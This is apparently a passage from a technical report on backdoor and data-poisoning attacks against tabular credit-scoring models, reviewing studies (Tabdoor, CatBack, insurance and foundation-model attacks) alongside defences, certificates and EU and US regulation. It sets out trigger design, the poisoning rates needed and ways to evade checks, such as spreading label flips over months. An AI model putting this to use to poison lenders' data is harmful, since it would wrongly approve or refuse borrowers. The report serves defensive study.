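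Here *r* is the estimated chance of repayment for a row with the trigger, and it rises with *w*. Solving gives a weight of about 2.2, which adds 64 points to the score. This raises a risky applicant with the trigger from 624 to 688, above a cutoff of 680. With 105 poisoned rows (0.1%), the trigger would add only 34 points, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

The trigger is an artificial shallow feature. It has the simplest possible link with repayment, and anyone who knows the trigger value can copy it. Unlike stated income, it has no connection with default until the attacker creates one in the training data.

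AUC doesn't reveal the attack because no applicant in the test set has the trigger, so the new weight doesn't change the applicants' ranking. The 525 planted rows can also shift the other weights slightly, but rarely enough to notice. A researcher has to add the trigger to test applications to see the backdoor.

### Transformers trained on Lending Club loans

In *Tabdoor*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted triggers in three transformers designed for tables: TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer. One of their datasets contained 588,892 Lending Club loans with 68 features, split evenly between good and bad loans. Without poisoning, the models classified 66–67% of these loans correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other datasets covered forest types, simulated particle collisions and artificial data.

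For the simplest trigger, the attacker set one, two or three features to values 10% above the top of their normal range and changed the label to the one the trigger was meant to produce. When the trigger used the most important features, the attack's success rate was close to 100% in most cases once more than 0.5% of the training rows were poisoned. In the loan data, 0.5% is about 1,900 of some 377,000 rows. At 3%, any single numerical feature was enough for the attack to work on every model. Accuracy on clean rows barely changed.

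A lender could easily spot values outside the normal range, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried a trigger made of ordinary values. It combined the most common value of each of three features, a combination that no real record in their datasets contained. This trigger needed a poisoning rate of up to 3%, since the model had to learn that the values mattered only together. On the particle data, a model trained on clean data already put almost 90% of rows with this trigger in the attacker's chosen class, so most of the apparent success there was evasion, in which altered inputs mislead a model that hasn't been poisoned.

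In a third version, the attacker added the trigger only to rows that already had the label they wanted. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments, although the loan data required about twice the poisoning rate. In lending, an attacker could do this without editing the table, by planting a borrower who repays the loan and so receives a true "repaid" label.

SAINT was generally the hardest of the three models to poison. It lets each row draw on other rows in the same training batch, and when the researchers switched this off on the forest data, the attack became more successful. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports that a later version of the study also found strong backdoors in XGBoost.

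These success rates, like Alparslan's, count predictions that cross 50%, so a trigger that succeeds by this measure may not pass a lender's stricter cutoff.

### Which features make good triggers

Across all 60 numerical features in the loan data, Pleiter and colleagues found no apparent connection between how heavily a model relies on a feature and how well that feature works as a trigger. In SAINT and FT-Transformer, less important features often worked better than the most important ones. An earlier study of Lending Club data had concluded that unimportant features make better triggers, but it compared only two sets of features.

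Important features did work better on the particle data and on the artificial table. The artificial table gives the cleaner comparison because its features had similar distributions and differed mainly in importance.

On real data, triggers also worked better in features whose values cluster tightly than in features whose values spread evenly. If values spread evenly, a trigger 10% beyond the top of the range is only about 2.1 standard deviations from the average, and many clean records lie nearby. But if most values cluster near the bottom of a long range, the same trigger rule can produce a value dozens of standard deviations from the average, which a network can easily separate from clean records.

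The choice of trigger feature made a large difference at very low poisoning rates. On the particle data, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one feature almost perfectly from about 20 rows (0.005%), but failed to learn a trigger in another feature at 0.1%. At 3%, the choice no longer mattered.

If a lender measures feature importance on ordinary applicants, a trigger should leave the ranking mostly unchanged, because those applicants' records don't contain it. A lender who compares rankings before and after retraining could therefore miss a backdoor, though the same check might reveal an attack that weakens a real feature's influence.

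### A trigger that shifts many features

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) designed a trigger that can use categories, such as occupation, as well as numbers. They convert each category into a number based on how common it is, then search for a single set of changes that makes a clean model more likely to put records in the attacker's chosen class. They add these changes to randomly chosen training rows, give those rows the chosen label and convert the categories back. The trigger shifts each row's existing values instead of replacing them with a fixed value, so the resulting values vary from row to row.

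The table shows results on census data, where the model predicts whether someone has a high income. Label 1 means high income and applies to 24% of people. The accuracy column is for the attack aimed at label 0.

| Model | Success at 1%, label 0 | Success at 1%, label 1 | Success at 2%, label 1 | Accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 96.9% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| SAINT | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 85.9% |
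| TabNet | 97.4% | 82.6% | 97.1% | 85.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the clean models'. The results for label 1 are stronger evidence of a backdoor than those for label 0, because 76% of people have label 0 and a model that ignored the trigger would already give that label to about three quarters of the rows.

This problem is much worse for the study's card-payment data, where 99.8% of payments are legitimate. The attack's reported success rate in making FT-Transformer classify payments as legitimate was 99.86% at poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. A model that ignored the trigger would score about the same if the rate was calculated over all test payments, not just the frauds. It seems to have been, because a rate based on only the hundred or so frauds in a test set could not be as precise as 99.86%.

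Even the label 1 results combine the effects of poisoning and evasion, because Tajalli and colleagues design the trigger to fool a clean model. They don't report how often it does so without any poisoned rows. They designed the trigger for XGBoost using TabNet, so the attack does not require knowledge of the lender's model. They also don't report repeated runs for these figures, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, the attack's success rate against SAINT for label 1 fell from 93% to 79% when the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 5%.

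The attacker doesn't need the full training table. When the attacker had access to 10% of the census data, the success rate at 2% poisoning was between 88% and 95% for the four models. On a smaller table of 11,162 bank-marketing records, it ranged from 52% for TabNet to 83% for XGBoost. Tajalli and colleagues also gave poisoned tables to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models automatically. At 2% poisoning, success was 98% on the census data and 97% on the bank-marketing data, and the service gave no warning.

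### Trees and networks at the same poisoning rate

Tajalli and colleagues compared three triggers at 2% poisoning, with label 1 as the target each time. The first was their own. The second put random but valid values in about 8% of the features, or roughly one feature in the census table. The third was the combination of common values from the earlier transformer study.

| Data and trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
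|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, random values | 87% | 88% | 53% | 100% |
| Census, common values | 15% | 17% | 2% | 19% |
| Census, CatBack | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, random values | 96% | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, common values | 29% | 78% | 24% | 99% |
| Bank marketing, CatBack | 100% | 100% | 88% | 97% |

XGBoost was no safer than the transformers. It was usually the easiest model to poison with simple triggers, probably because a tree can isolate an unusual value with one or two splits. TabNet was the hardest to poison in most of these tests.

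The trigger made of common values failed on the census data in all four models, probably because many clean records already contain it. Most people report no capital gains, for example. If thousands of clean records share the trigger, the roughly 520 planted rows can't change what the models predict for it.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) found that boosted trees were also vulnerable. It used SHAP values to choose an eight-feature trigger for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. Poisoning 1% of the training files (6,000) reduced the model's accuracy on malicious files with the trigger to less than 3%. For a neural network, the attack's success depended more on the number of features in the trigger than on the number of poisoned files.

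Pretrained tabular models can pick up a trigger without any training on the lender's data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* placed ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000 rows of network traffic (0.5%). The trigger then made TabPFN-2.5 classify 96% of malicious rows as harmless and made TabICL do so for 99.7%. At 2% poisoning, both figures were 100%. Clean accuracy was still above 99.8% with 20% of the context poisoned.

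This experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The trigger set some features to ten standard deviations above their average, far outside the range of the unpoisoned data. The clean models also separated harmless from malicious traffic almost perfectly, whereas loan outcomes are much harder to predict.

### A neural network and boosted trees in insurance

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, compared a neural network with LightGBM on two insurance tasks and got opposite results.

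The first task was to predict the size of health-insurance claims from 11,123 training records. The researchers added records that paired a pattern, such as a particular disease, city and job title, with a low claim. One added record (0.009% of the training data) halved both models' predictions for a person with identical details. Predictions for people who shared only the pattern also fell after a few additions, while the models' overall error hardly changed. When the planted records varied in their other fields, LightGBM's predictions fell more slowly, but the attack still worked on both models.

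This result probably overstates the danger to a credit-scoring model. A claims model predicts an amount, and training penalises the square of the error, so a planted claim far below the prediction has a very large effect on the model. A default model predicts a probability, so its error on one record can't exceed 1.

The second task, detecting fraudulent car-insurance claims, is closer to credit scoring because it has two classes and only 6% of claims are fraudulent. The training set had 12,335 records. In most cases, Kühlem and colleagues had to add at least 200 identical records labelled "not fraud" (1.6%) before the model classified even an identical claim as honest. In one case, 40 records (0.3%) were enough for the neural network. Those records included a car brand that appeared only three times in the original training data.

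Varied records worked less well. Even 1,000 of them (7.5%) didn't plant a working pattern in LightGBM. One attack on the neural network changed the prediction for the original planted claim but didn't work reliably on other claims with the same pattern. None of the attacks noticeably affected precision or recall.

The network looks more vulnerable in these fraud tests, but the models' settings may explain the difference. To catch more frauds, the researchers gave each fraudulent record 60.5 times the weight of an honest one in LightGBM, but 16 times in the network. If a leaf of a LightGBM tree contains one fraud, an attacker needs 61 planted "not fraud" records to bring the model's estimate below 50%. With a weight of 16, the attacker would need 17. The researchers also set LightGBM to keep at least 170 records in each leaf.

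A further test by Kühlem and colleagues supports the idea that a model's settings affect how easily it can be poisoned. A more complex LightGBM model, with up to 500 leaves per tree, a minimum of 20 records per leaf and more trees, was far easier to poison. Increasing only the maximum number of leaves, from 52 to 150, made no notable difference, perhaps because the minimum of 170 records per leaf prevented the trees from using the extra leaves.

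If a lender gave defaulters extra weight, planted "repaid" records would similarly become less effective. But planted "defaulted" records would become more effective, which would help an attacker who wants honest people refused.

### Could a real borrower use the trigger?

The main triggers in the Lending Club experiment consisted of the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate, which the platform sets, so a borrower could not have used them. Someone who can edit applications after grading could use them, but would usually be an insider. CatBack's trigger can involve any column, so an applicant might have to change many facts at once, including some that the lender checks.

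In a more realistic test from the insurance study, Kühlem and colleagues based a car-insurance attack on the features a claimant could most easily influence. This attack was less successful than the one that used rare values, and it failed completely when the planted records varied. They also point out that a dishonest broker or local branch could plant records and later send in customers who fit the pattern. A loan broker could do the same and, unlike a single borrower, could choose among applicants.

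The lender's data preparation can also erase a trigger. Suppose the 525 planted rows have an extremely high value of some feature, and a scorecard groups them in its top bin with 5,250 genuine borrowers, 351 of whom defaulted. The planted repayers raise the bin's odds of repayment from 14.0 to 15.5, which adds only 3 points, compared with 64 when the trigger had its own weight. A scorecard also can't learn a trigger that depends on a combination of ordinary values, because it adds up the points for each feature separately. None of these studies tested a binned scorecard, so the evidence for this protection is this calculation, not an experiment.

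Feature selection may remove a trigger too. For their fraud network, Kühlem and colleagues dropped columns whose correlation with the label was below 0.02. A column that marks the 525 planted rows would have a correlation of about 0.019 with default, so the same rule would remove it. Deleting duplicates would reduce identical planted rows to one. Using a ratio such as loan amount to income also weakens a trigger based on a particular amount, because applicants with different incomes get different ratios.

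In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023) studied models that banks apply to sequences of customer events. They describe data cleaning and routine model checks as easy ways to prevent poisoning. But they also built a poisoned model that passed such checks, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

The attacker also needs rows with the right label. In the Give Me Some Credit example, an outsider would have to repay 525 real loans to get them. The experiments that left labels unchanged suggest that an outsider could plant a trigger through real repayments, but the researchers could put the trigger in any suitable row, while an outsider would first need a lender to approve the loans.

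The population may change before the labels are ready. Tajalli and colleagues simulated this on the census data by shifting a quarter of the columns in all test records and in a quarter of the training records, then retraining the models at 2% poisoning. The trigger still succeeded 99% of the time with SAINT, but only 19% with TabNet.

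## Checks, training methods and rules that limit the damage

Lenders can look for false records before training, choose a training method that limits each record's effect on the model, and test the finished model before they use it. False records are hard to identify because genuine lending data also contain surprising outcomes. Some safe-looking borrowers default and many risky ones repay, so a method that removes surprising records tends to remove genuine defaults first.

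### Checks on the training table

The cheapest protection is to record the sources of each row, including the application, the bureau report and the payment ledger behind the label, along with the name of anyone who later changed a value. The lender can then recompute each label from the ledger. If the training table lists a loan as "repaid" but the ledger shows 90 days of missed payments, someone has changed the label or made a mistake. This check catches insiders who can edit the training table but not the ledger, and it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. It doesn't work for labels that come from a credit bureau, and it doesn't detect fake borrowers who actually repay.

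Alparslan recommends read-only access for everyone who doesn't need to record cases. The same limits should apply to the programs that assemble the data, because anyone who can alter those programs can choose which rows the model is trained on. A log of the rows behind each prediction may also deter insiders, who would know that deleting a false row wouldn't hide it.

Before each prediction, Alparslan searched the model's context for exact duplicates of the applicant and found every planted copy. Without an attack, the search flagged 2% of test rows on average, which would mean 200 false alarms a month for a lender with 10,000 applications a month. The same search would help protect a random forest, but it has to run when the applicant applies, because before training, a planted copy of a future applicant usually has no match in the table.

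An exact search misses the copy if its income is changed by one dollar. Searching for rows in the same bins would catch the altered copy, but it would also match many honest borrowers, because six features with five bins each allow only 15,625 combinations and Give Me Some Credit has 105,000 training rows.

A related check searches the table for records with identical features but opposite labels. It would catch the "anchoring" attack on German Credit, which added such records, but would miss a flipped label on a borrower whose features match no other record.

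Nearest-neighbour checks extend the search to similar records. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) take each record's 50 nearest neighbours and measure the average distance to those with the same label and to those with the opposite label. A record is suspicious if the neighbours that share its label are far away and those with the opposite label are close.

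In lending, a simple check of this kind can make the poisoning worse. The bin in the scorecard example holds 400 repayers and 100 defaulters. If an attacker relabels 50 of the defaulters as repayers, nine in ten borrowers in the bin have the label "repaid". A check that flags every record whose label differs from most of its neighbours' labels then flags none of the 50 false labels and all 50 of the remaining genuine defaults. If the lender deletes the flagged records, the bin has no recorded defaults left. The check can find safe borrowers falsely labelled "defaulted", but it also flags genuine defaults, so someone should compare the flagged records with the ledger before removing any.

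Comparing whole groups with earlier batches works better. The 50 flips lower the bin's default rate from 20% to 10%. With 500 borrowers in the bin, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the fall is far too large to be chance. The default rate of the whole 10,000-borrower table falls only from 20% to 19.5%, which is little more than one standard error for a table of that size. A lender therefore has to compare outcomes bin by bin. The population stability index of a feature won't help, because label flips leave the features unchanged.

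An attacker can get around this comparison by spreading the flips over several months. If the same 500 borrowers arrive in 12 monthly batches, each batch has about 42 of them and needs only about four flips. The bin's default rate then looks 1.6 standard errors too low each month, which is easy to dismiss. Comparing each month with the one before is even less useful, because after the first month both contain the poison. The lender needs to add up the months and compare the total with a fixed, older period. Even then, a recession or a new loan product could also cause a difference, and the comparison fails if the older period was also poisoned.

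### Leaving out the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues designed a defence called TRIM for the linear regressions they had attacked. It assumes the defender knows that the table holds *n* clean records and *p* poisoned ones, but not which records are which.

1. Pick *n* records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Use this model to predict the outcome of all *n* + *p* records, and measure the error on each.
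3. Keep the *n* records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the total error stops falling.

TRIM may keep some poisoned records, but only those close to the fitted line, which do little harm. In the Lending Club experiment, which predicted interest rates, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of the clean model's at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. It did equally well on medical data and at least as well on house prices, where it took an average of 0.02 seconds.

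Older methods were much less reliable. On house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, made that error three times worse. A method that rejects any record whose inclusion harms the model raised the ridge error by 18%. These methods work best against outliers or single records with a large effect, but the attack used many records that resembled legitimate ones.

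Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If α = *p*/*n*, the best possible choice of *n* records gives a model that fits at least a share 1 − α of the clean records well:

mean squared error on those records ≤ clean model's training loss / (1 − α)

With five poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, the proven limit on loss is about 5% above the clean model's loss. But TRIM doesn't always find the best set of records to keep, so the proof doesn't cover every model it produces. A real lender would also have to guess the number of poisoned records, *p*. Guessing too low leaves poisoned records in the training data, while guessing too high removes good ones.

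The method is badly suited to predicting default. If a lender dropped the worst-fitting 5% of the Give Me Some Credit training data, or 5,250 records, nearly all of them would be genuine defaults. This is because, at an estimated risk of 10%, a defaulter has an error of 0.9 and a repayer an error of 0.1. Losing 5,250 of the 7,018 defaulters would raise the average score by about 40 points. A false "repaid" label in a group with a 20% risk has an error of only 0.2, so it would stay in the data.

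The lender could instead drop 5% of each class. That removes only 351 defaulters, but they are the ones who looked safest, so the model then underestimates how often safe-looking borrowers default.

Filters that discard unusual records can make a model less accurate for rare but honest borrowers. Suppose 300 farmers, who repay in one large instalment after the harvest, have a 5% default rate, and a filter discards all their records as outliers. The model then scores farmers like other borrowers with irregular payments, whose default rate is 12%. A farmer who should score 685 gets about 657, and a lender with a cutoff of 680 refuses the loan.

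### Limits on what a few records can change

Larger leaves and monotonic constraints make trees harder to poison, but they can also make scores less accurate. Suppose a minimum leaf size of 500 puts 60 borrowers with a 30% default rate in the same leaf as 440 borrowers with a 5% rate. The leaf's default rate is 8%, which gives everyone in it a score of 670. The 440 safer borrowers would have scored 685 on their own, enough to get loans, but at 670 they are refused.

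A monotonic constraint makes a model less accurate where the pattern in the unpoisoned data reverses. For example, people who use none of their available credit may be riskier than people who use a little, because some of them have no recent repayments to judge. A model that must never raise its risk estimate as credit use falls cannot learn this.

Another way to limit the damage from poisoned data is to split the training records among several models that vote. Bena and colleagues tested this on data about emails and molecules. Their attacker relabelled between 2% and 11% of the training records, always from the class the model was supposed to find. The equivalent in lending is relabelling defaulters as repayers.

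Bena and colleagues give each record a risk score based on the nearest-neighbour check, how close the record is to the boundary between the classes, and how close it is to the centre of the opposite class. The most successful version sends all the highest-risk records to a single model, so that they can affect only one vote, and divides the rest evenly.

Recall is the share of the target class that a model finds. On the emails, the risk-based ensembles' recall was on average 0.005 lower than a single model's when up to 5% of labels were false, and 0.031 higher when 6% or more were false. The method therefore did not improve recall on average at the rates that count as small in this report.

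On the molecule data, splitting the training records among several models lowered recall. Even when the researchers gave the method a list of the false records, the ensembles' average recall was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a single unprotected model. There were only 1,525 training records to share among up to 33 models. Deleting every false record and training one model gave 0.84, still below the 0.94 reached on clean data. The attack had concentrated on certain kinds of molecule, so deleting the false records left few examples of them. A lender that finds false labels should therefore correct them from the ledger where it can, rather than delete the rows.

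These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Bena and colleagues set the thresholds for their warning signs separately for each attack, and a lender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The results also depend heavily on the method's settings. One version sent so many records to a single model that recall fell by 0.47.

### Proving that a decision cannot change

A certificate is a proof that up to a stated number of bad records cannot change a particular decision, whichever ones the attacker chooses. Bena and colleagues describe a design by Levine and Feizi that provides such proofs by splitting the data. For example, a lender might divide 28,000 records into 100 parts, train a separate model on each, and refuse an applicant by 70 votes to 30.

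1. Each record belongs to only one part, so one poisoned record can affect only one model.
2. At worst, that model switches its vote from "refuse" to "approve", which reduces the lead by two.
3. After 19 switches the vote is 51 to 49, and the lender still refuses. A twentieth switch would produce a tie.

The decision therefore withstands at least 19 poisoned records, or about 0.07% of the table. For a vote of *a* to *b*, the general formula is

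*r* = (*a* − *b*)/2, rounded up, − 1

The proof holds only if the lender assigns each record to a part based on that record's content alone. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which turns the content into a number. If the content includes the label, relabelling a borrower can move the record to another part and affect two models, so the same vote withstands only nine flips. The lender must also do the binning, feature selection and tuning separately for each model. If the lender calculates weights of evidence once from the whole table, a single false label can affect all 100 models and the proof no longer holds.

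Splitting the records among many models could greatly reduce accuracy. Each model has 280 records, which include only 14 defaulters if the default rate is 5%. Even an estimate of the average default rate from so few records has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With a cutoff at 5.9%, about a quarter of the models would by chance refuse an applicant whose true risk is 5%. An ensemble with more models can tolerate more poisoned records, and Bena and colleagues note that some certified ensembles use over 1,000. If this table were split among 1,000 models, each would learn from 28 borrowers, one or two of them defaulters.

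A single decision tree can have a certificate without any voting. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) assumes that an attacker may have added up to *r* records, so the clean table is one of those that remain after removing up to *r* rows. Removing up to 10 rows from 1,000 gives about 10²³ possible tables, which is far too many to try, so the paper's tool, Antidote, calculates ranges instead.

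Suppose a refused applicant lands in a leaf of 500 borrowers with 100 defaulters, and up to 10 of the 500 may be fake. The default rate among the genuine borrowers is then between 90/490 and 100/490, or 18.4% to 20.4%, and the score is between 639 and 643. That whole range is below the cutoff of 680, so the fake records can't have caused the refusal if the splits stayed the same. Because the fake records may have changed the splits, Antidote also follows every other split that the algorithm might have chosen without them. If all the possible paths lead to the same decision, Antidote has proved that the fake records didn't change it.

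Drews and colleagues tested the tool on medical records, flowers and images of handwritten digits, but not on credit data. Using two-level trees trained on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, they proved for 38 of 100 test images that up to 64 planted records (0.5% of the training data) could not have changed the result. Each proof took an average of about 800 seconds. On simpler black-and-white versions of the images, the average running time rose from 0.3 seconds for one-level trees to 933 seconds for four-level trees.

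In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021), Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended the method to label flips and missing records. The table gives the percentage of test cases for which they proved that label flips could not change the prediction.

| Dataset | Training records | 0.1% flipped | 0.2% flipped | 0.4% flipped | 1% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
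| Drug use | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 4,629 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Census income | 32,561 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | Out of memory |

At a poisoning level of 0.05%, or 16 records, 95.8% of the census income predictions passed the test. The others aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so some safe predictions fail. All these trees have only one or two levels and choose the more common outcome in each leaf. A lender would need a version that compares the range with the lender's own cutoff.

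Knowing where false labels could be makes the proofs stronger. On the census data at 0.4%, the proportion rose from 34.8% to 71.0% when Meyer and colleagues assumed that only the labels of women recorded as low earners could be wrong. A lender that suspects one broker or branch could make a similar assumption, but the proof doesn't hold if the false records came from somewhere else.

Certificates can also protect some groups better than others. On the reoffending data at 0.4%, Meyer and colleagues obtained proofs for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The best split separated the outcomes less cleanly for Black people, so fewer flips could change the majority outcome. A certificate proves only that a prediction would stay the same, not that it is correct.

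Neither tree method covers random forests or boosted trees, but the partition vote does, because its proof holds for any model that gives the same result when trained twice on the same records.

### Tests on the finished model

Before replacing a model, a lender can score a fixed panel of applicants with the old and new versions and examine every decision that changes. If the panel has 2,000 randomly chosen applicants, about 100 of them will come from a bin that holds 5% of borrowers, and a 23-point rise in all their scores would be obvious. A group that makes up 0.1% of borrowers will have about two members on the panel, and there is a one-in-seven chance that it will have none. Choosing 50 people from every small group would help for the groups the lender thinks to include.

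Using the panel doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it won't reveal an attack on one applicant unless that applicant is on it. It also shows no change if the old model was trained on the same poisoned data. As in the experiments, the baseline for judging the number of changes is how many occur when the model is retrained on clean data.

The panel can also reveal simple triggers. The lender replaces one feature at a time with each of its possible values and looks for jumps in the score that have no good explanation. The trigger worth 64 points in the earlier example would stand out. Triggers that combine several features are much harder to find. With the 68 features of the Lending Club experiment and 20 values for each, there are about 400 million combinations of three feature values.

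In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) developed a more efficient search for backdoors in image classifiers. They first repair a suspect network using a small set of trusted images, then look for changes to an image that affect the original network more than the repaired one. Their repairs removed every backdoor they tested, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on one dataset and 2.5% on another, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. They also found that adding more poisoned images made a backdoor easier to detect but harder to remove. It is unclear how well this would work for loans, since a trusted set of 1% of the Give Me Some Credit training data would be 1,050 borrowers, with only about 70 defaulters.

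In a champion–challenger comparison, the lender runs its current model (the champion) alongside an alternative (the challenger). If both learned from the same table, false labels that shift a whole bin will shift both models. The comparison is more useful if the challenger learned from an older, trusted batch or is a different kind of model. One false copy of an applicant can distort the prediction of a fully grown forest but barely affects a logistic regression, so the prediction of a scorecard used as the challenger would often conflict with a poisoned forest's prediction for the targeted applicant.

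Two models can disagree even when neither is poisoned, and someone has to review the applications on which they differ. If they disagreed as often as the Taiwan Credit networks trained with different random seeds, reviewers would have to check 70 to 430 of every 10,000 applications.

The lender can eventually detect some of the damage from repayments. Among the first 100 loans to people in the bin with 50 false labels, it would expect 10 defaults and see about 20, which is more than three standard errors above the expected number. With a 12-month performance window, the lender would need at least a year to notice this. Wrongful refusals never show up in repayments. To find them, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the extra losses.

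### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. It also requires, where appropriate, technical measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that try to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning.

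The Article doesn't set a poisoning rate that a model must withstand or require a particular defence. It covers deliberately misleading inputs as well as training data, which matters for pretrained tabular models because they take labelled records as input at prediction time.

The Act applies only to an "AI system", which it defines partly by the ability to infer outputs from inputs. It is less clear whether a simple scorecard meets that definition than it is for boosted trees or a neural network. Judging by its title, Poretschkin's study is about when data-driven systems have the ability to infer.

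As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ease the burden on companies, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected and says the amendment took effect on 27 July.

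The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in use when the rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that keeps the same design but retrains the model on new records might argue that the rules don't apply, even though each retraining gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned data.

### US guidance for banks

The main US guidance on model risk dates from April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the principles they had used since 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 OCC bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

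The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical and AI models, except generative and agentic AI, so it applies to both scorecards and boosted trees. It isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of model risk leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices.

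The guidance's sections on developing, validating and monitoring models don't mention deliberate attacks on training data, but several of the recommended practices would help against them. Under the guidance, banks should assess the quality and relevance of their data, compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, and have independent experts challenge its design. One way to check that a design is sound is to compare the model with others. The guidance also covers data from outside vendors, and banks should consider the combined risk when several models rely on the same data. For example, a corrupted credit-bureau feed could affect every model that uses it.

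None of this requires a bank to test how its model responds to poisoned records. The guidance also lets banks decide how often to validate their models, based partly on how often the models change. A bank that retrains every month but validates once a year could use a poisoned model for most of a year before anyone examines it.
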